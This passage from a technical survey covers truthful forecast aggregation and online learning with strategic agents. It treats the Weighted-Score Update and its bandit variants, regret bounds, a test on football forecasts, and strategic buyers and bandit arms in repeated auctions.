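With the quadratic loss, qᵢ can be the stake-weighted average of the other reports. If C reports 0.75, it now matches its benchmark and gets back exactly its stake. A component still does best by reporting honestly, because it cannot affect its own benchmark.

The organiser now keeps the money that a participant could previously have claimed when forecasts disagreed. With the honest reports of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, it keeps about 1.31 of the 40 in either outcome. The mechanism is therefore not exactly budget-balanced, but the organiser never has to add money.

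It also gives up normality. Suppose three components with equal stakes report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The middle one has a benchmark of 0.4 and an expected profit of zero under its own belief. If the first component changes its report to 0.4, matching that belief, the benchmark rises to 0.55 and the middle component's expected profit becomes positive. Chen and colleagues prove that arbitrage exists under any rule that satisfies normality, has continuous payments and never takes money from components that all agree, so a rule that prevents arbitrage must give up at least one of these properties.

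However, the design doesn't stop groups from profiting by coordinating their reports. If A and B both report 0.75 under the new rule, their combined payment rises by 0.30 in either outcome. C's payment stays the same, and the organiser's surplus falls from 1.31 to 1.01.

Group arbitrage is an older problem, and it also affects payments from outside funds. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, trace it to work by French in 1985 and by Chun and Shachter in 2011, who showed that every strictly proper score allows it when the organiser pays components separately. Freeman and colleagues propose a rule that avoids it as long as no report is too close to 0 or 1. For n components, they define S = Σⱼ pⱼ − n/2 and pay

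Sᵏ + k(r − pᵢ)Sᵏ⁻¹,

where r is the outcome and k is an even number. A group's total payment depends on its members' reports only through their sum, so moving everyone to the average gains nothing. If k is large enough, raising the sum lowers the group's payment on a dry day, and reducing it lowers the payment when it rains. No coordinated change can therefore be at least as good in both outcomes and better in one.

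The rule is hard to use in practice. With five components and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the proof requires k above 35, and Freeman and colleagues put the largest possible payments at around 10¹³. Dividing all payments by a huge constant would make them affordable, but then components whose reports average close to one half would receive almost nothing, whatever they reported.

The rule can also pay inaccurate components more than accurate ones. For example, with k = 2, three components might report rain probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If it rains, the two that reported 0.9 receive 0.24 each, and the one that reported 0.1 receives 0.88. Each component still does best by reporting its own belief, but an aggregator could not use these payments to decide which components to trust.

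*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) settled the theoretical question by finding strictly proper rules that prevent arbitrage. Part of the payment under these rules makes a group's total depend only on its average report, and the rest ensures that changing this average lowers that total in at least one outcome.

Freeman and colleagues also consider rules that are truthful only in the weak sense. One of these pays a fixed amount if the report assigns a probability above one half to the actual outcome. No group can guarantee itself a gain by coordinating under this rule, but a component with a belief of 0.6 has no reason to report 0.6 rather than 0.9. Adding a payment to everyone based on the median report gives components a reason to report their exact beliefs, because any component's report might be the median.

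### Putting more of the stake at risk

Transfers under the weighted-score mechanism are often small. For example, C gave rain a probability of 0.2, and when it rained, C lost 5.55 of its stake of 20. A component that reports anything other than 0 or 1 is certain to get some of its stake back, and no component can more than double its money. Lambert and colleagues show that this cap on profits applies to every mechanism with the five properties, so a mechanism with larger payouts must lack at least one of them.

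| Mechanism | How it raises the stakes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Parimutuel betting | Losers forfeit their whole stake | Truthfulness, and reports of probabilities |
| Parimutuel score | Divides the pool in proportion to stake times score | Truthfulness, normality and the assurance that an honest component expects no loss |
| Adaptive score | Scores half the components on a scale set by the others' reports, and repeats this for every possible half | Normality and sybilproofness |
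| Coin-flip score | Half the time, scores only which side of one half a report is on | A payment that depends only on stakes, reports and the outcome |

The parimutuel score is the same calculation as multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1, followed by normalisation. In the rainy example, it pays A 15.53, B 13.18 and C 11.29, so C loses 8.71 instead of 5.55. The normalisation also creates an incentive to shade forecasts.

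Lambert and colleagues suggest that this rule is approximately truthful in large groups, because a single component has little influence on the total. But, as with normalised weights, a large group doesn't remove the incentive to misreport if its members agree. Suppose a very large crowd reports 0.2 and uses the quadratic score. The crowd's average score is 0.36 if it rains and 0.96 if it does not, so each unit of a newcomer's score earns 2.67 times as much if it rains. A newcomer with a belief of 0.5 does best by reporting about 0.73, and making the crowd larger would not change this.

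The coin-flip score avoids this problem. On heads, it applies the usual quadratic formula. On tails, each component scores 1 if its report was on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. In the rainy example, A and B receive 15 each on tails, and C receives 10. Both scores are proper, so an honest report is best whichever way the coin lands, and the quadratic score makes it the only best report before the flip. The mechanism keeps all five properties if the coin flip is treated as part of the outcome.

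A lottery gives the whole pool to one component, and each component's chance of winning equals its share of the weighted-score payments. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) studies lotteries of this kind. In the rainy example, A would win all 40 with a probability of about 34%, so its expected payment would still be 13.525. A component that maximizes its expected payment would report the same probability as before. A risk-averse one might stake less or stay out, even if its forecasts were good.

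## Weight updates that make honesty pay in the next round

The weighted-score mechanism moves stakes between components without changing their total. Freeman and colleagues turn it into a learning rule by using each component's current share of the weight as its stake, and its payment after the outcome as its share in the next round. Because the total doesn't change, the new shares still add up to 1, and the aggregator never has to divide them by their sum. Under multiplicative weights, that division gave components a reason to shade their reports.

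With a total stake of 1, the payment rule becomes

πᵢ ← πᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ = Σⱼ πⱼℓⱼ.

Here ℓ̄ is the components' average loss, weighted by their shares. If the aggregator selects one component at random, ℓ̄ is also the aggregator's expected loss.

The same conversion works for any wagering mechanism that balances its budget and never takes more from a component than its stake. If the mechanism is truthful, the resulting update is too, because a misreport that raised a component's next share would also have raised its payment in the wager. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, point out that the conversion also works in reverse, since a truthful rule that calculates the next shares from the current shares, the reports and the outcome is itself a truthful wagering mechanism.

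### Why components stake only part of their share

A truthful wagering mechanism can still be a bad learning rule. Suppose one of three rain models has a loss of 1 on each of the first ten days, while the other two have no loss. For the next 990 days, the first model has no loss and the other two each have a loss of 1 per day. The first model is the best over the whole period, with a total loss of 10 against 990 for each of the others.

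If the models stake everything, each bad day multiplies the first model's share, π, by 1 − 1 + π = π, which squares it. The share falls from 1/3 to 1/9 to 1/81, and after ten bad days it is 3⁻¹⁰²⁴. A good day can at most double a share, so the model needs more than 1,600 good days to get back to 1/3. The aggregator follows the other two models to the end, and its regret is about 980. Longer series don't help much, because about log₂ T bad days at the start are enough to keep the share from recovering within T days.

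Freeman and colleagues therefore let each component stake only a fraction η of its share, with η no higher than one half, and keep the rest. The new share is the payment on the staked part plus the part held back:

πᵢ ← ηπᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄) + (1 − η)πᵢ = πᵢ(1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)).

This is the Weighted-Score Update, or WSU. It has the same form as multiplicative weights, except that the loss is relative to the average, so a component gains share when it does better than the average and loses share when it does worse. With η = 0.033, the first model's share falls only from 0.333 to 0.264 over the ten bad days, and it recovers soon afterwards.

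In an ordinary round, WSU behaves much like older rules such as Hedge. When three equally weighted models report rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and it rains, WSU with η = 0.5 gives them shares of 0.365, 0.345 and 0.290, while Hedge gives 0.365, 0.344 and 0.291. Mortazavi and colleagues explain that the results are similar because WSU is a linear approximation to Hedge around the average loss. They also note that the formula matches an older algorithm, ML-Prod, when all components use the same learning rate. Their new finding was the formula's connection to honest reporting.

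### The proof of truthfulness

WSU is truthful because it stakes part of each component's share in a truthful wager, and no report can change the part held back. As in the wager, a component's report affects its next share only through its own loss, which has a fixed negative coefficient, here −ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ). With a proper loss, the honest report therefore gives the highest expected share.

In the earlier three-component example, one component estimates the chance of rain at 0.5, both rivals report 0, and η is 0.5. The component did best under multiplicative weights by reporting 0.533. Under WSU, that report gives it a slightly lower expected weight in the next round than reporting 0.5 would.

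| Report | Share if rain | Share if dry | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.4167 | 0.3056 | 0.36111 |
| 0.533 | 0.4202 | 0.3018 | 0.36099 |

Both expected shares are lower than the 0.386 expected under multiplicative weights. This doesn't affect the component's decision, since it can choose its report but not the update rule.

For the quadratic loss, the expected cost of reporting p instead of b is

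ηπ(1 − π)(p − b)².

The penalty for misreporting is small at the learning rates that suit long series. With η = 0.033 and one third of the total weight, a component that misreports by 0.1 loses about 0.00007 of the total weight. Reporting honestly is still strictly best, but a modest outside reason to misreport, such as an audience that dislikes surprises, could easily outweigh the penalty. The proof also covers only the next round's share, and Freeman and colleagues give an example in which a component that plans two rounds ahead gains slightly by misreporting.

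### The proof of the regret bound

The proof uses the fact that no share can exceed 1. Whenever the aggregator does worse than the best component, that component's share grows. It starts at 1/K, so it can grow by a factor of at most K, and this limits how far the aggregator can fall behind.

Let Lₜ be the best component's loss in round t minus the average loss. After T rounds, its share is

(1/K) · (1 − ηL₁)(1 − ηL₂) ··· (1 − ηL_T) ≤ 1.

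Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Σₜ ln(1 − ηLₜ) ≤ ln K.

The next step uses the inequality ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x², which holds for x up to one half. This is where the proof needs components to stake no more than half their share. Substituting and dividing by η gives

−Σₜ Lₜ ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Lₜ².

The left-hand side is the aggregator's total loss minus the best component's, which is the regret. Each Lₜ is between −1 and 1, so the last sum is at most T:

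R ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

Setting η = √(ln K / T) makes the two terms equal and gives R ≤ 2√(T ln K). Because components report honestly, the bound also applies to belief regret.

For three components and 1,000 days, WSU's learning rate is 0.033 and its bound is about 66, compared with 47 for Hedge. WSU's bound is √2 times Hedge's for a series of any length. Both are upper limits, so WSU doesn't necessarily perform worse by that factor.

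The bound holds for any proper loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is convex, the bound also holds when the aggregator averages the reports instead of selecting one. If nobody knows how long the series will be, the aggregator can guess a length and, each time the series outlasts the guess, double it and restart with equal shares. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4. It also weakens the incentive slightly, because a report on the last day before a restart has no effect on the next share.

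### When the aggregator sees only one report

Under bandit feedback, a component's share can directly determine its income. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of an agency that selects one forecaster to research each event and pays only that forecaster a fixed fee, say $1,000. A forecaster's expected income from the next event is then the fee times its chance of selection.

WSU cannot use the usual loss estimates for bandit feedback directly, because dividing by a small probability of selection can make them very large. If a selected component has a 1% share and a loss of 1, its estimated loss is 100. With η = 0.033, the update multiplies its share by about −2.3, which gives a negative probability. EXP3, the standard version of Hedge for bandit feedback, avoids this problem because it multiplies shares by an exponential, which is always positive.

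Freeman and colleagues solve it by adding uniform exploration, and they call the result WSU-UX. The aggregator selects component i with probability

π̃ᵢ = (1 − γ)πᵢ + γ/K,

where γ is the fraction of rounds in which it ignores the record and selects at random. Every component now has at least a γ/K chance of selection, so no estimate can exceed K/γ. If γ is at least 2ηK, the shares stay valid.

Exploration doesn't affect honesty, because no report can change the uniform part and the selected component's next share is still a linear function of its loss. As a side effect, the selected component's share falls unless its loss is zero, because the aggregator has no other reports to compare its report with. A better forecast makes the drop smaller.

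The regret bound has four terms:

R ≤ γT + (ln K)/η + ηKT/γ + 2ηKT.

The first term is the cost of exploring, and the second is the cost of learning slowly. The other two come from noise in the estimates. Increasing γ reduces the noise but adds exploration, and lowering η reduces the noise but slows learning. The best compromise gives

R ≤ 2(4T)^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3).

For three components and 1,000 days, this bound is about 750, which is a weak guarantee when the largest possible regret is 1,000. It also grows faster with T than the bound for EXP3, which is of order √(KT ln K). If a series becomes 1,000 times longer, T^(2/3) grows 100-fold and √T about 32-fold.

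Freeman and colleagues could not tell whether a better proof would close this gap, but Mortazavi and colleagues show that it would not. For any permitted η and γ and any long enough series, they construct losses that give WSU-UX a regret of at least order T^(2/3).

Their main construction needs only two components. For the first 1% of rounds, component 1 has a loss of 1 and component 2 has none. For the rest, the losses are reversed, which makes component 1 the best overall. During the opening phase, component 1's share shrinks almost to nothing, but exploration keeps selecting it now and then. Its estimated loss is then close to 2/γ, so the estimates for the best component are extremely noisy for part of the series. Mortazavi and colleagues prove that the regret is at least

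c₁/η + c₂ηKT/γ + c₃γT

for some positive constants. Multiplying the three terms together cancels both η and γ and leaves a constant times KT². Lowering one term therefore raises another, and for a fixed number of components their sum is always at least of order T^(2/3). (The formula leaves out very small η and very large γ, but then slow learning or exploration alone costs that much.)

### Getting the square-root rate back

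The lower bound applies to WSU-UX, not to truthful rules in general. Zimmert and Marinov trace the problem to the straight-line approximation, which penalises a component for noise in its estimated losses.

Suppose the aggregator selects a component once in ten rounds, its loss is always 1, and η is 0.05. Its estimated loss is 10 in one round and zero in the other nine. Ignoring the average loss, the straight-line update halves the component's share. If the aggregator had seen the true loss every round, the update would have cut the share by 5% ten times, leaving 60%. Hedge leaves 61% in both cases, because ten factors of exp(−0.05) equal one factor of exp(−0.5). Under WSU-UX, a component that the aggregator rarely selects loses extra share just because its estimated losses are erratic.

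The simplest remedy is to reduce the loss before estimating it. Zimmert and Marinov replace ℓ with

ℓ(1 − η/π̃),

which gives the largest discount to the components that the aggregator selects least often. In the example, the component keeps 75% of its share instead of 50%. This overshoots Hedge's 61%, but a more exact correction would involve the square of the loss, and the update must stay linear in the loss to be truthful. The overshoot doesn't spoil the proof, and regret falls to order √(KT ln K), the same as for EXP3.

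Their theorem sets γ = ηK/2, which appears to be a mistake. With that value, η/π̃ can exceed 1 for a component with a tiny share, so a higher loss would increase its share and remove its incentive to report honestly. Setting γ = 2ηK instead satisfies the condition in the lemma they cite and changes only the constant in the bound.

Another of their rules, LB-Prod, needs neither exploration nor division by the probability of selection. The aggregator takes ηπℓ from the selected component and distributes it among all the components, including the selected one, in proportion to the squares of their shares. Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the aggregator selects the first component, its loss is 0.4, and η is 0.5. The aggregator takes 0.1 from it and returns 0.066, while the other two receive 0.024 and 0.011. The new shares are 0.466, 0.324 and 0.211. The selected component's new share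 falls linearly with its loss, so it has no reason to shade its forecast.

Zimmert and Marinov's third rule, TS-Prod, has regret of order √(KT) over long series, which is the best possible rate under bandit feedback even when the components are honest. If the losses come from a fixed distribution and one component is clearly the best, the rule's regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

| Rule | Feedback | Truthful for the next round | Worst-case regret, order of |
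|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Full | No | √(T ln K) |
| WSU | Full | Yes | √(T ln K) |
| EXP3 | Bandit | No | √(KT ln K) |
| WSU-UX | Bandit | Yes | T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3) |
| WSU-UX with reduced losses | Bandit | Yes | √(KT ln K) |
| LB-Prod | Bandit | Yes | √(KT ln T) |
| TS-Prod | Bandit | Yes | √(KT) |

For general losses, truthfulness need not worsen the rate under either kind of feedback. Komiyama and colleagues point out that these results assume myopic components.

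### A test on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested their rules on forecasts from a public FiveThirtyEight competition. Before each National Football League game, the website published information about the two teams' past performance, and participants gave a probability that each team would win. The data cover 267 games in each of the 2018–19 and 2019–20 seasons. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second forecast every game.

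For each number of components K, the researchers drew ten random groups of K people from these complete forecasters and ran each algorithm 50 times on every group. They measured regret with the quadratic loss.

WSU performed almost identically to multiplicative weights, both when the aggregator selected one forecaster and when it averaged the reports. Hedge did better than either. Under bandit feedback, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3. (ELF-X, a rule for components that plan ahead, had higher regret than WSU.)

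On these data, truthfulness reduced performance only slightly compared with multiplicative weights. The experiment could not measure the benefits of truthfulness, because every algorithm received the same reports. Those reports may not have been honest. FiveThirtyEight ranked participants on a public leaderboard after each game, and a forecaster who wants to finish near the top has a reason to exaggerate.

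A season is also too short to test the theory for WSU-UX. With five components and 267 games, its regret bound is about 419, but no algorithm's regret could have exceeded 267. WSU-UX was therefore certain to beat its bound, which Freeman and colleagues note it did by a wide margin. The good result doesn't conflict with the lower bound, which concerns long series with specially constructed losses.

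Another test simulated 50 components over 2,500 rounds, with a different group performing best in each half. WSU again matched multiplicative weights, and WSU-UX came close to EXP3. Hedge did worse than the other algorithms in this test, so its advantage on the football data isn't universal. Every averaging rule had negative regret, because the average of the reports was better than any single component.

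### Selecting several components at once

Many competitions reward more than one forecaster. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, give the example of a 2023 contest that paid prizes to the top eight forecasters of college basketball results. In their model, the aggregator selects m of the K components each round, and each component acts to maximise its chance of being selected.

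The direct solution is to treat every group of m components as a single component and run WSU on the groups. A component's chance of selection is the sum of the shares of the groups that contain it. This sum is linear in the component's loss, so a component still does best by reporting honestly. However, the method needs a weight for every group, which means more than 75 million weights when choosing 5 components from 100.

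Sadeghi and Fazel offer two methods that need less computation. One adds random noise to each component's total past loss and selects the m components with the lowest noisy totals. If the aggregator scores a group by its members' average loss, regret is of order √(T ln(K/m)). With suitable noise, such as Laplace noise, a component's best report is also close to its belief. However, this guarantee is loose over a single season. With 284 games and 5 places, it allows a report to differ from the belief by up to 0.16 when there are 20 components and up to 0.26 when there are 100.

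The other method runs m copies of WSU, each filling one place. Its regret is higher by a factor of about √m, but it can also handle cases where a group does well if any one of its members does. In those cases, the guarantee compares the aggregator with only a fraction of the best group's score, and that fraction can be as low as 63%.

This second method, which Sadeghi and Fazel describe as exactly truthful, is truthful for a component's share within each copy of WSU. But a component's incentive depends on its overall chance of getting any of the places. That chance is not linear in the component's loss, because a copy draws again if it picks a component that already has a place. In the earlier example, a component believes 0.5 and both rivals report 0. If there are now two places, with η = 0.5 and the average-loss score, an honest report gives the component a 0.68244 chance of selection,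 and a report of 0.465 gives it 0.68253. The gain is tiny, but it shows that combining truthful rules does not always produce a truthful rule.

The two methods had similar regret on forecasts from the 2022–23 football season. To simulate misreporting under the noise-based method, Sadeghi and Fazel added random errors to the forecasts, within the range the guarantee allows. Random errors partly cancel across forecasters, but deliberate shading might push many reports in the same direction.

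### Where Hedge still has the advantage

WSU matches the best possible regret rate for general losses. For the quadratic loss, Hedge can do much better if it averages the reports, because its regret is then of order ln K and does not grow with time. By contrast, the WSU regret bound for three components rises from 66 over 1,000 days to 663 over 100,000. Freeman and colleagues ask whether a truthful rule could match Hedge for the quadratic loss, and Sadeghi and Fazel still listed the question as open three years later.

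Hedge's guarantee applies to reports, though, and it requires a learning rate that doesn't depend on the length of the series. Shading is worst at high learning rates. With η = 0.5, the component in the three-component example would report about 0.537 under Hedge instead of 0.5. This adds about 0.0014 to its expected quadratic loss each round, or 1.4 over 1,000 rounds. With nine rivals reporting 0 instead of two, it would report about 0.62, and the extra loss over 1,000 rounds would be about 14.

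These amounts are small next to the WSU bound of 66, so an aggregator concerned only with accuracy might reasonably choose Hedge and tolerate some shading. But the extra loss can grow in proportion to the length of the series, and Hedge's guarantee does not limit it. A learning rate that falls as the series gets longer would limit this loss. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, with such a rate, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge is approximately truthful and has no regret against beliefs. But lowering the rate replaces Hedge's ln K guarantee with a bound that grows with √T, like that of WSU.

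## What changes when a component plans several rounds ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), a component that cares only about its weight in the next round does best by reporting honestly. Many components would have reason to look further ahead. An agency might pay a forecaster each time it selects that forecaster, or sign a long contract with whichever forecaster has the most weight at the end of the season. Such a component might accept a slightly lower expected weight in the next round in return for a higher one later.

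### A formula for what a component wants

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* covers all such preferences with one formula. In round t, component i maximises the expected value of

Σₛ αᵢ(s | t) · πᵢₛ.

The sum runs over the later rounds, from s = t + 1 to T + 1. Here πᵢₛ is the component's chance of selection in round s, and αᵢ(s | t) is the value it places in round t on being the one selected in round s. These values can't be negative, and at least one must be positive. Round T + 1 is an extra selection after the last outcome, so that the last report can also influence a selection.

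| What the component wants | α(s \| t) |
|---|---|
| Selection in the next round (a myopic component) | 1 for s = t + 1, otherwise 0 |
| Selection at the very end | 1 for s = T + 1, otherwise 0 |
| Selection in one particular round | 1 for that round, otherwise 0 |
| As many selections as possible | 1 for every later round |
| Selections soon rather than late | γ^(s − t), with γ between 0 and 1 |

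Because α depends on t as well as s, the relative weight a component gives to each future selection can change over time. On Monday it might give weight only to Friday's selection, and on Tuesday only to Wednesday's. The reports it planned on Monday may then no longer be its best choice on Tuesday. If the relative weights stay the same, it can choose a plan in the first round and gains nothing by departing from it later.

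The designer of an aggregator rarely knows its components' objectives, so they would like honest reporting to be optimal for every possible α. Komiyama and colleagues point out that it is enough to check components whose objective depends on only one later round. If honest reporting maximizes the chance of selection in each later round separately, it also maximizes any weighted sum of those chances. The check is also necessary, because the formula allows objectives that depend on only one round.

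### How WSU fails over two rounds

WSU does not pass this test. Freeman and colleagues prove it with two components and two rounds of forecasting. With only two components, the update simplifies to

π ← π + ηπ(1 − π)(ℓ′ − ℓ),

where π is the first component's share, ℓ is its loss and ℓ′ is its rival's loss. The amount at stake in a round is therefore proportional to π(1 − π), which is largest when the two shares are equal and shrinks as either component pulls ahead.

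Both components start with a share of 0.5. In the first round, component 1 estimates the chance of rain at 0.7 and its rival reports 0.4. In the second round, component 1 estimates the chance at 0.6 and its rival reports 0. Component 1's payoff depends only on its share after both rounds.

Start with the second round, where nothing remains to plan for and honesty is best. By its own beliefs, component 1 expects to beat its rival by the squared difference between the two forecasts, which is 0.36. Whatever share π it brings into the round, it expects to leave with

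π + 0.36ηπ(1 − π).

This expression rises with π at a decreasing rate, so a component that maximises it acts risk-averse in the first round, giving up a little expected share to make its share less variable. It can do this by moving its report towards its rival's, because if the two reports were identical, the outcome would not change the shares.

With honest reports in both rounds, component 1's expected final share is

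0.5 + 0.1125η − 0.00188η³.

The last term is the loss from variation in the component's share after the first round. Misreporting by a small amount d in the first round lowers the expected share by 0.25ηd² but reduces the loss from variation in proportion to d, so some misreport always leaves the component better off. The best first report is about 0.0227η² below the belief. With η = 0.5, that report is about 0.694.

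| First report | Share after rain | Share after a dry day | Expected share after round 1 | Expected share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.5338 | 0.4588 | 0.5112500 | 0.5560146 |
| 0.694 | 0.5333 | 0.4598 | 0.5112455 | 0.5560185 |

The misreport lowers the expected share after the first round, as it must under WSU, but raises the expected final share by about four millionths. Freeman and colleagues use a first report of 0.699 and state that it beats honest reporting when η is above 0.0703, but the correct threshold is about 0.149. Their formula appears to contain an error, with a coefficient of 0.112499944 where the calculation gives 0.11249975. Their conclusion still holds, because a smaller misreport raises the expected final share at lower learning rates.

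The size of the misreport depends on α. If component 1 gives equal weight to selection after each of the two rounds, the penalty for misreporting counts twice and the best first report is about 0.697. If it gives the later selection half as much weight as the earlier one, the best first report is about 0.698.

Looking further ahead, by contrast, increases the shading. At η = 0.033, the rate that suits a series of 1,000 days, component 1 would shade its first report by about 0.00002 with one more round to come. If the second round's beliefs and reports instead repeat for 100 rounds, and only the share at the end matters, the best first report is roughly 0.698, according to a calculation that ignores the randomness of the later outcomes. The shading is then about 90 times as large, but the gain is still only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the total weight.

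Freeman and colleagues leave open whether WSU can ever create a large incentive of this kind. Even when components plan ahead, they expect WSU to work better in practice than their own alternative, which awards each round to one component by lottery and makes truthful reporting optimal for planners. In the WSU example, a component has little reason to misreport its belief, but planning ahead is worth much more in other kinds of repeated interaction.

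### A patient buyer

Website publishers sell advertising space through automated exchanges, and many of these auctions attract only one bidder. The publisher's revenue then depends on the minimum price it sets, and it may face the same bidder thousands of times a day. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) models this as a seller who names a price each round and a buyer who accepts or refuses. The buyer knows what the space is worth to it, and the seller must learn this from the buyer's replies.

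Suppose the seller sets prices with a no-regret algorithm. If the buyer accepts every price below its value, the algorithm ends up charging almost the full value. But if the buyer refuses every price above a few pence, even when its value is higher, the algorithm learns that higher prices earn nothing and soon offers a few pence. The seller has no regret, because no fixed price would have earned more given those refusals. An algorithm with lower regret lowers its price sooner.

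Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. Belief regret makes the same correction for forecasts. They also let the buyer discount the future, so a purchase t rounds from now is worth γᵗ times as much as one today. The buyer's horizon, T_γ, is the sum of these discount factors, which is about 10 rounds when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99.

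One of their algorithms starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a constant β after each refusal, and never raises it, so accepting a price never leads to a higher one. For 1,000 rounds, their formula sets β at about 0.969, a cut of roughly 3% per refusal. The next table shows the results when the space is worth 0.8 to the buyer in every round. A seller who knew this value could earn 800.

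| Buyer | Refusals before the first purchase | Price from then on | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 0.780 | 773 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.9 | 15 | 0.627 | 617 |
| Strategic, γ = 0.99 | 52 | 0.198 | 188 |
| Strategic, no discounting | 115 | 0.028 | 25 |

The patient buyer gives up 115 purchases and then pays almost nothing for the other 885. For the impatient buyer, the later savings don't make up for waiting that long. Amin and colleagues prove that this algorithm's strategic regret is at most of order T_γ√T, so regret per round approaches zero if the buyer's horizon, T_γ, is short enough compared with the length of the series, T.

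Their second algorithm handles a buyer whose value varies from round to round. It works in phases. In each phase it tests every price for a number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part of a phase, since those replies don't affect later prices. Lying during the tests can bring lower prices later, but the buyer misses purchases it would have liked to make. Longer tests give better estimates and also discourage lying, because the buyer would have to miss more purchases to influence the price.

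No seller algorithm can guarantee low regret unless the buyer discounts future rounds. Amin and colleagues show that for every seller algorithm, some buyer causes strategic regret of at least T_γ/12. If the buyer is as patient as the seller, T_γ equals T and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof relies on the buyer's ability to act throughout as though it valued the space differently. The whole series then amounts to a single auction in which the buyer chooses once from a menu of price sequences, and no single auction can extract nearly the full value from every possible buyer. A seller could still learn the buyer's values, for example by posting random prices regardless of the replies, but it couldn't use them to set prices, because the buyer would change its replies as soon as they affected the price.

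These buyers are theoretical, but Amin and colleagues cite an empirical study of search advertising that found bidders behaving strategically, at a cost to the seller.

### Delay as a defence

If the buyer's impatience protects the seller, the seller can increase that protection by learning slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general method in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. In their setting, a principal moves first and an agent responds. For example, a seller posts a price to a buyer, or a security service allocates patrols and an attacker then picks a target. The agent discounts the future by a factor of γ per round, perhaps because it leaves after each round with probability 1 − γ.

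Suppose the principal ignores each response for D rounds. All the benefits that the agent could gain from misleading the principal today then lie at least D rounds away. If each round is worth at most 1 to the agent, those benefits are worth at most

γᴰ/(1 − γ)

in total, seen from today. The agent will not give up more than that in the current round, so its response is close to the one that a myopic agent would choose.

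The required delay grows quickly as the component becomes more patient. Under Haghtalab and colleagues' formula, keeping the possible sacrifice below 0.01 requires a delay of 70 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 922 rounds when γ is 0.99. In a series of 1,000 rounds, a 922-round delay would leave the principal hardly any time to act on what it had learned.

The method also needs a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors, because the agent may still shade every response slightly in the direction that does the most harm. The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of the algorithm in rotation, each handling every Dth round, but this can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues get lower regret in several settings by collecting responses in batches and choosing more carefully what to test in each batch. For pricing, they reduce regret from order T_γ√T to order √T + T_γ, apart from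 logarithmic factors, so the agent's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. These algorithms assume that the principal knows γ. A principal that doesn't know γ can run several copies with increasingly long delays and compare what they learn, but patience then multiplies the regret again.

### Arms that keep back reward

So far only one party has been strategic, but *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies several at once. In an ordinary bandit problem, a principal repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and collects its reward. Here each arm is a strategic party, such as a contractor or fund manager, who receives the reward privately, decides how much to pass on, and keeps the rest. The principal sees only what the chosen arm passes on. An arm that keeps more earns more in that round but risks being chosen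 less often later.

Competition does not always stop arms from withholding rewards. Suppose arm 1 receives 1 each time the principal chooses it, arm 2 receives 0.8, and the principal uses EXP3. If arm 1 always passes on slightly more than 0.8, the principal learns to choose it nearly every time. But both arms can do better by passing on nothing.

| Reward per round, approximately | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Principal |
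|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 outbids arm 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Neither passes anything on | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the second case, both arms look equally worthless, so the principal chooses each about half the time. It has no regret, since neither arm on its own would have yielded more.

The threat of retaliation removes each arm's incentive to pass on a small amount and take all the business. If the arms can see each other's payments, each can pass on nothing for as long as the other does the same, and pass on everything once the other pays. A principal with low regret will then stay with the defector only if the defector also passes on nearly everything, so the principal's low regret makes the threat credible. In Braverman and colleagues' proof, where both arms receive 1 a round, a defector gains at most the principal's regret bound plus 1, which is negligible over a long series.

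The arms can aim for equal market shares without seeing each other's payments, as long as they know which arm the principal chose. With two arms, an arm that has fallen behind and is less likely to be chosen next passes on a token amount until it catches up. If it falls too far behind, it concludes that the other has cheated and passes on everything. Braverman and colleagues show that, with two arms and any low-regret algorithm, such a strategy leaves the principal with a vanishing reward per round, and neither arm can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by departing from it. With K arms, their proof requires that the best arm's average reward exceed the second-best arm's by no more than a fraction 1/K.

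This result proves that a bad outcome can be stable, but it doesn't show that arms would reach it. The token-payment strategy requires each arm to know the principal's algorithm and to calculate its own chance of selection every round. Braverman and colleagues also leave open whether the same algorithms have other stable outcomes in which the principal does well.

A principal can avoid the problem by asking the arms for their average rewards at the start instead of learning from their payments. In the mechanism that Braverman and colleagues propose, the principal picks the arm that reports the highest average and demands the second-highest figure from it every round, dropping it for good if it ever pays a different amount. At the end, every arm gets a few rounds in which it may keep everything. The number of these rounds depends on the arm's opening report through a logarithmic scoring rule,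 which makes it best for the arm to report honestly. In the example, the principal would receive nearly 0.8 a round. Because all the learning happens at the start, the mechanism fails if the arms' quality changes later.

### What sets the size of the incentive for a forecaster

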